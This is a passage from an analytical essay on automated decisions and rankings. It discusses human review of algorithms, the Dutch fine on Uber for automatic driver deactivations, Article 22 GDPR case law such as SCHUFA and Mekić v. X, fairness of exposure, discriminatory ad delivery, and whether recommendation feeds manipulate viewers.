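Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than removing the human and leaving the algorithm in charge. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Amsterdam's trial of Smart Check came fairly close to the first step. An agency could also test its reviewers by mixing files with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch.

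The proposal has drawbacks. Public approval takes time, and a public that dislikes welfare recipients might approve a harsh system. A well-tested algorithm would still leave a refused applicant with no one to talk to. But Green's demand for evidence seems reasonable even to someone who rejects the rest of the proposal, since an agency that relies on its reviewers ought to know whether they find errors.

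### People who only appear to decide

A person can also be present in a process without influencing it. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. It defines a human in the loop as someone with meaningful influence over particular cases, up to the power to override the machine. This definition excludes programmers and designers.

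In most court hearings, a human decides and everyone can see it. An automatic refusal labelled as automatic is equally clear. Problems arise when appearance and reality differ. A machine may have full control while a human appears to decide, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call skeuomorphic humanity, after designs that imitate an older object. Conversely, a hidden person may do the work of a supposedly automatic system, as when a remote driver steers a robot that seems to move by itself.

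They give two reasons why the mismatch matters. People who don't know that a decision was automated can't contest it properly. An applicant who thinks an official weighed her file may use her appeal to dispute a judgement that nobody made. The public also loses the chance to decide whether it wants a given kind of decision automated, because it doesn't know this has happened.

Much of the dispute over nH Predict is about whether UnitedHealth's doctors judged each case themselves or deferred to the algorithm's estimate. A doctor's signature on a denial doesn't show which happened. It would help to know how long the doctors spent on each file, what else they read, and what happened to those who often disagreed with the estimate.

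Regulators have set a similar standard. In 2018 guidelines quoted by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, Europe's data protection authorities (then including Britain's) said that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If she routinely applies the machine's results, the decision still counts as automated.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

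Uber received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. According to the Dutch data protection authority, which imposed it, the company had no human reviewer. The case began when 171 French drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained on their behalf to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the Ligue's complaint to 2020, while *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026), from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, dates it to 2019. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

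Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended accounts when it detected signs of fraud, such as detours that inflated a fare or trips a driver accepted without meaning to complete. Low ratings could also lead to suspension, and if they stayed low, the Dutch authority found, the software could close the account permanently.

On 21 August 2026 the authority announced a fine of €824,990,000. Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that only one GDPR fine has been larger. The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States.

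The authority's reasoning follows the two conditions of Article 22. It found that no human took part in the deactivations and that drivers with blocked accounts could no longer earn money through the app. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. As PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out, the GDPR doesn't forbid a company to score drivers or remove them. Uber's offence was to let software do it alone. According to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, the authority specified that human review counts only if it can change the outcome.

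Uber disputes the findings and the amount of the fine, and has appealed. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The authority says Uber did automate them in some cases of low ratings. According to Key4biz's *Uber multata per quasi un miliardo di dollari in Olanda* ("Uber fined almost a billion dollars in the Netherlands"), Uber also says the investigation concerned "historical policies" it abandoned years ago. The authority agrees that the conduct has stopped.

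Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of that turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The small number of drivers is a fair point about the size of the penalty, but it also suggests that human review would have taken little staff time. At an hour per driver, one employee could have reviewed all 126 cases in less than a month, though suspensions for suspected fraud would have added to the load.

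A quick look at each file would have achieved little, though. A reviewer who sees an average rating of 4.3 and a cut-off of 4.5 can confirm only that the rating is below the cut-off. To find a mistake, she would have to read the comments, check whether a few hostile passengers had lowered the average, and ask the driver what happened. In that conversation she could also explain the decision and hear the driver's side, even if the rating was deserved.

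### Review before the decision or after it

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Lawmakers had sent the bill to Governor Gavin Newsom by 3 September 2026. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists human review, notice to the worker and access to data among the duties the bill would place on employers who rely mainly on such a system. The reviewer would have to "corroborate" the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), and the worker could ask to see the data behind it.

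The year before, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion. He objected that it would have required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. The narrower bill does not cover job applicants.

SB 947 would be stricter than Article 22 on dismissals in one respect. A European employer can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a manager took a meaningful part in the decision. Under SB 947, the employer would still have duties if the decision relied mainly on the system, even if a manager took part. If corroboration means finding support beyond the system's output, a manager who merely reads the score and signs would not satisfy the bill. Employers would probably argue over what counts as relying mainly on a system, since a manager can always say that she considered other things too.

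The United Kingdom relaxed its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets an organisation make automated decisions on the basis of its legitimate interests, whereas EU law requires a contract, legal authorisation or consent. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that the organisation must still tell people about the decisions and offer a way to contest them, including review by a human. The law firm adds that Uber's process might still have been illegal in Britain.

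The British approach lets software act first and a person review the decision later if someone asks. That may be enough for a small refund, but a driver who loses her account on Monday and gets it back on Friday has lost most of a week's income. She also has to know she can ask. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch authority didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

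Reviewers who must approve every case may stop reading closely, while those who look only at contested cases have more time for each and can hear from the person affected what the file omits. For decisions that cut off someone's income, an employer could, at a tolerable cost, have one reviewer check each decision before it takes effect and a different reviewer handle appeals.

EU law may move closer to the British position. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would also make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

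### Too many outputs to review

These rules suit decisions that arrive in hundreds or thousands. Uber's system for offering trips to drivers already handles far more. Key4biz reports 3.75 billion trips and deliveries in the last quarter of 2025, about 41 million a day. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)*, an extract from a Dutch class action, argues that Uber's automated pay and trip allocation also violate Article 22. The case concerns about 241,000 drivers, according to The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск* ("Uber drivers file a first-of-its-kind lawsuit"). Uber says that drivers receive different offers for the same trip because of factors such as location data, dynamic pricing and promotions, not because of their past behaviour.

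Even if the drivers win, Uber could hardly have an employee approve each offer while a passenger waits. It would have to change how the system sets pay and allocates trips, or find an exception that allows the current system.

A social media feed is even harder for a person to check. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each of the 1,700 or so candidate posts for X's main feed would need nearly two and a half hours to check one ordering for one user. If 200 million people each opened a feed ten times a day, the platform would produce 2 billion orderings daily. A reviewer would also struggle to say what counts as an error, since no fact about the world makes it correct to rank a post fourth rather than ninth.

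People can still review individual cases where the platform makes a yes-or-no decision about a post or account, such as removing it or labelling it as spam. For the ordering itself, they can oversee only the design, by setting the weights, trying a change on a sample of users before releasing it, checking whether it pushes some kinds of author far down the ranking, and withdrawing it if the results are bad. Green's institutional oversight suits this work better than case-by-case review because it judges a system before anyone uses it.

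Brennan-Marquez and colleagues would not count any of this as a human in the loop, and the difference matters to someone who writes a post. If she asks why only 40 people saw it, an engineer might be able to explain how the weights lowered its ranking, but nobody at the platform ever considered whether it should have reached more people.

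## When does being ranked amount to being decided about?

An author whose post reached only 40 people was never refused anything, but she may have lost as much as someone who was. Whether a system has decided about the people it ranks depends on how the ranking distributes opportunity and how closely viewers follow its order.

### How a ranking divides attention

Suppose recruiters search a job site for accountants. The system scores Anna 0.81 and Beth 0.80, so it lists Anna first. If the first place gets 30% of recruiters' attention and the second gets 15%, a difference of 0.01 in score gives Anna twice Beth's chance of being noticed. Few models are precise enough to distinguish 0.81 from 0.80, so the order may be little better than chance, but the system repeats it in every search.

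A lender's threshold also separates nearly identical people. But whether an applicant gets the loan doesn't depend on who else applied, whereas Beth would drop to third if a stranger with a score of 0.805 joined the site.

Those percentages are invented, but position does have a large effect of its own. When the European Commission fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, it cited evidence that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The page was the same in both places, so its quality can't explain the loss.

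In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018), the computer scientists Ashudeep Singh and Thorsten Joachims treat attention as a good that a ranking distributes. Write vⱼ for the attention that place j draws, and Pᵢⱼ for the probability that the system puts person i in that place. The person's exposure is then

eᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ × vⱼ

One standard they propose makes exposure proportional to merit, so that exposure divided by relevance is the same for everyone. They state it for groups, but it also works for two people. Anna and Beth together get 45% of the attention, so in proportion to their scores, Anna should get about 22.6% and Beth 22.4%. The site could achieve this by listing Anna first in 51% of searches and Beth first in the rest. Recruiters would lose almost nothing, because the two candidates are almost equally good. Always listing Anna first would be proportionate only if her score were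 twice Beth's.

Small differences in score can also produce a large difference in exposure between groups. In Singh and Joachims' example, three men score 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and three women score 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77, so the men take the first three places. If attention falls with rank at a standard rate, giving place j an exposure of 1/log₂(1 + j), the men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women's average score is about 4% lower than the men's, but their average exposure is 45% lower.

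Proportional exposure has limits. It relies on the model's scores, so if the model underrates women, they will still get too little exposure. It also distributes attention rather than jobs. A recruiter who looks at Beth more often may still hire Anna every time, and varying the order can't split a single vacancy between them. Still, when their scores are close, it's hard to see why Anna deserves twice the attention.

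### Job advertisements that reach mostly men or mostly women

Advertising systems also rank, but the people who miss out are the viewers. Each time someone opens Facebook, the system chooses which ads to show based on what each advertiser will pay and how likely that person is to respond. An employer can therefore target all adults but reach mostly men, because the system predicts that men are more likely to click.

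Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues demonstrated this in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought job advertisements on Facebook and specified the same target audience for each. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Housing advertisements also reached audiences that differed by race.

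The researchers tested whether users' own reactions caused the skew, with men clicking more on some advertisements and the system then showing those advertisements to more men. They made stereotypically male and female pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery remained skewed, which suggests that Facebook's system was using the picture itself to predict who would be interested.

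The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements in 2022. In the settlement, Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with the wider audience the advertiser chose, and adjusts delivery if the makeup of the two groups differs by sex or estimated race. This is close to fairness of exposure in practice, since it corrects the totals for groups without ensuring that any individual sees a particular advertisement.

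Global Witness, a campaign group, placed test job advertisements on Facebook and asked only that they reach adults who lived in or had recently visited the country concerned. It and a Dutch women's rights foundation then petitioned the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In Opinion 2025-17, dated 18 February 2025, the institute found that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by sex, MediaLaws reports. The algorithm had shown advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and Meta should have monitored and adjusted it, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

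France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. NDTV reported that Meta disagreed. Neither finding forced Meta to change anything, because the institute's opinions aren't binding and the French body made a recommendation.

The Dutch institute relied on equal treatment law, as the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira explains, so it did not have to identify a decision about any particular woman, and no woman had to prove that she would have seen the mechanic's job, applied and got it. Few women could have brought such a claim, because people rarely know which advertisements they have missed. But equal treatment law covers only certain characteristics. If the system hid good jobs from people who click slowly, the harm might be just as large, but equal treatment law would probably not help them.

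### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals regardless of sex or race, but only against fully automated decisions with serious effects. Companies that produce scores have argued that they do not make decisions.

A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, what lay behind her score. SCHUFA told her only in general terms how it calculates scores. It argued that it had merely supplied a probability and that the lender had made the decision, Mondaq reports. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

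The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have owed her no explanation because it had made no decision. By treating the score as a decision, the court placed the duty to explain it on SCHUFA.

The ruling also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, even if the person has not objected, according to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*. In February 2025 the same court added that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to an authority or a court instead of refusing to answer, as Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making*.

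This reasoning also applies to some rankings. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and the recruiter reads the first 20 applications. In Fabbri and Salgado's scheme the software is decision support, because the recruiter chooses and the applicants bear the consequences. That seems right for the 20, but for the other 380 the ranking amounts to a decision. It works like a threshold, except that the cut-off depends on how many applications the recruiter is willing to read rather than on a policy.

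An employer could measure how strongly its recruiters rely on the ranking by moving some randomly chosen applications from place 50 to place 5 and recording how many lead to interviews. If 12% of the applicants moved to place 5 get an interview, compared with 1% of those left at place 50, then the ranking largely determines who gets one, whatever the recruiters believe about their own judgement. If the rates are nearly equal, the recruiters are also considering applicants further down the list.

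Allocating trips to drivers, which the Dutch class action against Uber challenges, is even closer to a plain decision. If an app offers each trip to one driver at a time, the second-ranked driver gets nothing unless the first declines. Losing a single trip matters little, but a driver who regularly comes second will lose much of her income.

A social media feed has no equivalent of the bank in the SCHUFA case, because no single viewer who scrolls past a post has refused its author anything important. The author's loss is the sum of thousands of small choices, each made from a different list, so it is harder to identify anyone who drew strongly on the ranking and thereby decided what happened to her.

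### Lost reach in court

Two courts have nevertheless applied Article 22 to people who lost reach on social media. Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with over 20,000 followers on X, criticised a European plan to scan private chats for images of child abuse. His post of 11 October 2023 contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged the post, and his account and posts stopped appearing in searches. X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he learned of it from other users who couldn't find him. X lifted it five days later, after concluding on review that he had broken no rule.

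Mekić asked X for his data and for an explanation of any automated decisions, and X referred him to its privacy policy. When he went to court, X argued that the restriction on his account was not an automated decision because people had set the detection system's parameters. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the district court, disagreed. It reasoned that people design every system, so the question was whether a person took part in this particular restriction.

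The harder question was whether a few days of reduced visibility had affected Mekić significantly. The court took its test from the guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities, which say that an effect must be great or important enough to deserve attention. The decision must have the potential to significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent effect, or, at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination.

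The Amsterdam District Court gave two reasons for finding that the restriction met the test. Mekić uses his account to promote himself professionally, so lost reach affected his work. X might also have reported him to an American child protection organisation, which could have led to trouble entering the United States. The second reason is weak, since the court also found no good evidence that X had reported him. Without it, the ruling rests on about five days of lower visibility for someone who uses X professionally. On that basis, many journalists, musicians and shopkeepers would have a similar claim.

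The remedy was modest. The court accepted that X may restrict accounts while it investigates, but faulted it for failing to inform Mekić. It ordered X to explain the factors behind the restriction and hand over records about his account, with a penalty of €4,000 per day of delay. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely upheld the order. It read X's unredacted notes and allowed X to withhold only employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The court did not cap the daily penalty, EFE reported in *Un tribunal neerlandés obliga a X a revelar uso de datos* ("A Dutch court orders X to disclose its use of data").

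The appeal was mainly about access to data and trade secrets, so it helps little in deciding whether lost reach is a significant effect. Claudia van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament that the judgment applied the existing right of access and did not reinterpret it (van Bruggen's *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, 2026).

Stolle (2024) summarises the other case, from Belgium, in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*. Early in 2021, Meta deleted some of a politician's posts, attached warnings to his Facebook page, and reduced the page's reach without telling him, a practice known as shadowbanning. Meta cited hate speech and other breaches of its rules. In June 2024 the Ghent Court of Appeal held that only the shadowban affected him significantly enough to meet Article 22's threshold, because it limited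 his ability as a politician to spread his message.

The shadowban probably counted for more than the deletions because each deletion removed one post, while the shadowban reduced the audience for everything he published. Meta might have justified the automation as necessary for its contract with him, but it had provided no human intervention and no way to contest the shadowban.

The court could also measure the loss in money, because the politician had paid for advertisements to reach his own followers. It observed that the shadowban had not affected his paid advertising, which gave the impression that Meta imposed only penalties that cost it nothing. He received €27,279.03 in damages.

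He lost on a further point that is more relevant to ordinary rankings. His reach recovered somewhat after 2021 but stayed well below its 2020 level, and he argued that the shadowban was still in force. Meta replied that reach depends on how its system ranks each post, which varies with the type of content, how often he posted and how followers responded. It had also changed the ranking for everyone in 2021 to reduce what it called social content. The court found this persuasive and held that he had not proved a continuing shadowban. He got damages for 2021 but none for his reduced reach in later years.

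### Advertising under the same test

Under the guidelines that Rechtbank Amsterdam used, most targeted advertising does not have a significant effect, such as a fashion retailer's advertisement to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. An advertisement can have a significant effect depending on how intrusively a company has tracked the person, what she would expect, how the advertisement reaches her, and whether it exploits a known weakness. For example, someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans may take out a loan and fall further into debt.

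These factors mostly concern an advertisement's effect on people who see it, but the harm in the Facebook job cases fell on people who were never shown the ads. The guidelines say that denying someone an employment opportunity can be a significant effect, and the National Law Review lists rejected job applications alongside lost income and refused credit. But a woman who never sees an ad for one mechanic's job hasn't applied for anything, and she can find other vacancies. Her loss becomes serious only if the system steers her away from such jobs for months, through thousands of separate choices about what to show her. Article 22 fits a single refusal much better than the combined effect of those choices.

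### California and other American states

American states have mostly avoided the question by listing the outcomes that count. California's privacy agency finalised its regulations on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and Rijo notes that businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules give people a right to be notified, to be told how the technology works and, in many cases, to opt out. They apply when a business uses the technology for a significant decision, meaning one that provides or denies financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare.

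The final text expressly excludes advertising to a consumer from its definition of a significant decision. A November 2024 draft would have covered profiling for behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements according to what people have done online. The agency dropped this provision in 2025 after businesses, a group of state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the agency was exceeding its mandate. Its board also had doubts about the cost. The omission was easier to defend because Californians already had a right to stop businesses from sharing their data for advertising across websites.

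The regulations contain no similar exclusion for content ranking, but they hardly need one, because ordering posts in a feed doesn't provide or deny a loan, a home, a school place, a job or medical treatment. Mekić's complaint would therefore probably fail in California at the first step. He lost professional reach, but under the rules the size of a loss matters only if the decision concerns one of those areas.

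The agency also narrowed the rules in a way that affects scores. The earlier draft covered technology that a person used as a key factor in deciding, which resembles the SCHUFA test. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules would not cover a ranking tool if the recruiter using it understands the ranking, considers other information and has authority to depart from the ranking. The 380 applicants would still have a good argument that the rules apply to them, because nobody read anything about them.

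Virginia's privacy law is narrower in another respect, because it lets people opt out of profiling only for decisions in which a company itself provides or denies a listed good. A credit bureau that just sells scores could say, as SCHUFA did, that it provides and denies nothing. The law also lets people opt out of targeted advertising, without showing a significant effect.

The lists are clear enough that a business can tell in advance whether they apply to it. They are weak where a job or a loan depends on an advertisement. If an advertising system never shows a Californian a vacancy, she has no claim under the new rules, though she might have one under civil rights law. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court allowed a 48-year-old woman to pursue a claim that Facebook had kept life insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex. As in the Netherlands, discrimination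 law covered a practice that the rules on automated decisions did not.

### Where the line falls

Mekić and the Belgian politician succeeded because the platforms had singled out their accounts. A practical reason to draw the line there is that a court can order a platform to lift a restriction on one account without taking anything definite from anybody else. But it can't give every author a right to a higher ranking, because moving one author up would push another down.

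But whether someone was singled out is a poor measure of how much they were harmed. Suppose a restriction cuts one author's audience from 10,000 to 6,000 for five days, while a change in the ranking weights cuts another's from 10,000 to 2,000 permanently. The first author may have a claim under Article 22. The second has lost far more but probably has no claim, because no step in the process singled her out.

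For opportunities with few places, such as an interview or a trip, it makes more sense to ask how far people rely on the order. If recruiters never read past the twentieth application, the software has rejected the applicant ranked 200th, and she should have the same claim to reasons and review as someone whose score fell below a lender's threshold. It shouldn't matter that the vendor calls its product a recommendation. A low rank for an ordinary post is one small influence among many on what happens to its author, and if each ordering counted as a decision, so would nearly everything a platform does. Discrimination law can still address the overall pattern if the losses fall mainly on one sex or race.

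Authors also have trouble finding out whether a platform has singled them out. Mekić could prove his restriction because anyone could search for his name and see that it was missing. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, points out that demotion within a feed is much harder to detect. In Mekić's second case, the Amsterdam court held that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had required X to tell him about the restriction and give reasons without waiting for him to ask. He won $1.87, a share of his subscription fee. But that duty, too, concerns restrictions on particular content or accounts, and an author whose audience falls by 80% can't tell from her own figures whether the platform restricted her or changed the weights for everyone.

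## Does it matter that the viewer still makes the choice?

Viewers seem to have less to complain about than the people a feed ranks, because nobody refuses them anything and they can stop watching whenever they like. This is the most common reason for treating feeds more leniently than automated decisions, and it is a good one if the viewers' choices really are their own.

Suppose Ruth opens a video app at ten in the evening, meaning to watch for ten minutes. Each video starts when the last one ends, and the system picks it based on what has held her attention before. At midnight she is still watching. Nobody forced her or lied to her, and unlike the loan applicant, she could have left at any point by closing the app.

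### Deciding for people and guiding their decisions

Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, calls automated decisions a coercive kind of design, with examples ranging from ticket machines to payday lenders. She uses the term "decision guidance" for systems that leave the choice to people but arrange what they see so that they will probably choose what the designer prefers. A search engine may list hundreds of thousands of pages, for instance, but most people look only at the first page or two of results.

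Yeung classes guidance as a form of nudging. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "nudge" for any way of presenting a choice that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit in front of chocolate cake is nudging her customers.

Most nudges stay as their designers left them. A speed hump, for example, slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Like other nudges, Google Maps leaves the driver free to ignore it, but it works out a new route if she misses a turning. Yeung calls nudges that are personalised and continuously updated in this way "hypernudges". The system adjusts what a person sees to her own behaviour and to trends across the population, and it sends data back to the designer, who can use them for other purposes. If Ruth skips two cooking videos and watches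 all of one about a shipwreck, the platform will probably show her another video about a shipwreck. It also keeps a record of what she watched and skipped, which helps it choose videos for people like her.

Yeung's argument suggests that guidance can be more troubling than automated decisions, though she accepts that those also raise serious concerns. An applicant who is refused a loan knows it and can object, but a viewer may not notice that anything has influenced her. If she resists one suggestion, the system offers another. A single change to a feed can also affect millions of people at once.

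Feeds and television channels can both reach millions of people, but a channel shows everyone the same programme, so viewers can discuss it and critics can attack it. Nobody else sees the sequence of videos that kept Ruth up until midnight, which makes it harder for others to discuss or criticise.

### Why accepting the terms doesn't settle the matter

Ruth accepted the app's terms when she signed up. Yeung thinks this does little to make the influence legitimate, because hardly anyone reads or understands such terms. She cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. A notice short enough not to overwhelm people leaves out details they would need.

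Companies also find uses for data that they didn't foresee when they wrote the terms. Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in other people's posts would affect what they posted. After the study appeared in 2014, Facebook claimed that the users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung doubts that either Facebook or the users had imagined such an experiment when the users accepted those terms.

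She also argues that agreeing to the use of one's data differs from agreeing to be deceived. She imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the door saying that healthier dishes are displayed more prominently so that customers will choose them. Customers who read the sign know about the nudge and can eat elsewhere, though the sign would probably make the nudge less effective. Facebook could similarly announce that it designs its feed to favour the political candidates it prefers. Users who read the announcement and stayed might count as having consented, but most would never read it.

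Ruth's app is less sinister. It is designed to keep her watching so that it can show her more advertisements, and most people know that apps do this. Yeung concedes that liberal political theory offers few objections to such techniques if a company discloses them and users agree, but she regards this as a fault in the theory. She writes that users who accept these services resemble compulsive gamblers more than the self-governing people liberals have in mind.

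Danaher (2017), in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, suspects that liberal theory has more resources than Yeung allows, and he seems right. Liberal philosophers have developed accounts in which autonomy requires much more than clicking "accept", although they disagree about Ruth.

### Wanting to watch and wanting to stop

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of free will starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Sider defines the terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as watch another video. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. An addict who hates his craving acts on a desire he doesn't want to be moved by, so his will isn't free in Frankfurt's sense, even if nobody controls what he does. Other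 philosophers took up Frankfurt's account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

At eleven o'clock Ruth may be watching while wishing she didn't want to, which on Frankfurt's account puts her in something like the addict's position. Or she may have changed her mind after a bad day and decided she needs a lazy evening. In that case the two hours are as much hers as the ten minutes would have been. The platform records 120 minutes of watching either way, so a system trained on those records has no basis for treating the two evenings differently.

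Perhaps Ruth never considers the question. Gerald Dworkin, who had developed a similar account of autonomy, revised it to answer objections to the requirement that people identify with their desires. In the revised version, autonomy involves being able to ask whether one identifies with a desire, whether or not one does. The feed meets this standard more easily, because automatic playback leaves Ruth able to ask herself whether she wants to go on, even though it gives her no natural moment to do so.

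A person can also lose control of one activity without losing control of her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous in general even though some cannot control their smoking. Ruth may manage her work and friendships well and still lose her evenings. One evening is a small loss, but if it happens five nights a week, she loses about nine hours she had meant to spend on something else.

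But a good novel could also keep Ruth up until midnight against her better judgement, and few people would say that the novelist had violated her autonomy. We can use Frankfurt's account to identify a conflict among Ruth's desires, but not to decide whether anyone has wronged her by causing it. For that we need an account that includes how other people influence her.

### Enough options, and independence from others

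The philosopher Joseph Raz held that people should make their own lives. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists the three conditions he thought this required: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning that others do not control one's choices through coercion or manipulation.

The defence from user choice is strongest on the second condition. Ruth could read, phone a friend, go to bed or open another app, and the feed removes none of these options. It may add some, since she might never have thought to search for shipwrecks. A refused loan removes an option, and if every lender uses the same model, the applicant may have no good way to buy a car or start a business. Automated decisions are clearly the greater threat to autonomy if we consider only the range of options.

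In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that philosophers should ask whether a person's options are optimal, not merely adequate. By that stricter standard, the lack of a way to set a limit in advance might count against Ruth's app, even though she has plenty of other things to do. But Wall also thinks there is no plausible case for providing everyone with an adequate or optimal range of options. His standard could show that Ruth's situation might be better, but not that the platform owes her the improvement.

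Having many options is little help to Ruth if somebody else controls how she chooses among them. On Raz's account, then, most of the case against the feed must rest on independence. The platform doesn't coerce her, so the question is whether it manipulates her.

### Influence that the viewer can't see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion offers her reasons she can assess, and coercion leaves her only one reasonable option. Both are open, so she usually knows what is happening.

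People are influenced all the time, and they mostly cope by taking the influence into account. Someone who knows that a salesman works on commission can discount his enthusiasm. Manipulation prevents this, and Susser and colleagues say it undermines autonomy because it can lead a person to pursue ends she hasn't chosen or to act for reasons that are not really hers. The harm lies in how she comes to decide, so manipulation does some harm even when it makes her healthier or richer. They allow that a large enough benefit, such as saving her life, could outweigh that harm.

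Whether Ruth's feed is manipulative depends on each part of the definition. Some of the influence is open, because she knows that the app picks videos to hold her attention. She may not know that it has learned to show her a certain kind of video when she is tired. Susser and colleagues think that merely telling people they are targets would not neutralise the influence. The targets would also have to understand who was influencing them, how and why. By that standard most feeds are at least partly covert, but so are most supermarket layouts. Susser and colleagues suggest that manipulation may come in degrees.

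The feed also has to exploit a weakness. Showing Ruth videos about shipwrecks because she loves them doesn't do that. Saving an especially gripping video for the moment when she usually leaves would exploit one, and so would feeding an anxiety to keep her watching. In 2017 a newspaper reported that, according to internal documents, Facebook could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them, but did not deny that it could.

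Intention is the hardest part to establish. Engineers who train a system on viewing time choose the goal and leave the method to the software. If Ruth is easiest to keep watching when she is lonely, the system may learn to exploit her loneliness, even if nobody at the company knows or wants this. Under the definition, that might not count as manipulation. The effect on Ruth would be the same either way, which suggests that the definition is too narrow for systems that discover their own methods. Once the company's own tests have shown what the system is doing, the company can hardly keep calling the effect unintended.

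In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) object that manipulation doesn't always reduce autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps people free themselves from social expectations. A user named Cordula becomes devoted to it, drops several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon instead. She has thought about all this and endorses it, so she is autonomous on the usual accounts. Yet Klenk and Hancock call the app's influence over her manipulation because it seems so overpowering.

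The example isn't a very good reply to Susser and colleagues. Cordula chose the app for its stated purpose, and nothing suggests that it hides what it does, so they could deny that it manipulates her. Klenk and Hancock need a case of covert influence that leaves the person's autonomy intact.

They have a better, more general argument. Whatever a person endorses, we can ask how she came to endorse it, then how she came to hold the values behind that endorsement, and so on without end. Manipulation could have influenced any step. If autonomy required that no step involve manipulation, nobody would be autonomous.

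Klenk and Hancock reasonably conclude that critics of online technology need evidence that people have lost autonomy, since a definition can't provide that evidence. A platform could ask a sample of viewers how long they meant to watch, turn off automatic playback for a random half of them, and see which group kept closer to its plans. It could then ask those who stayed longer whether they were glad they had.

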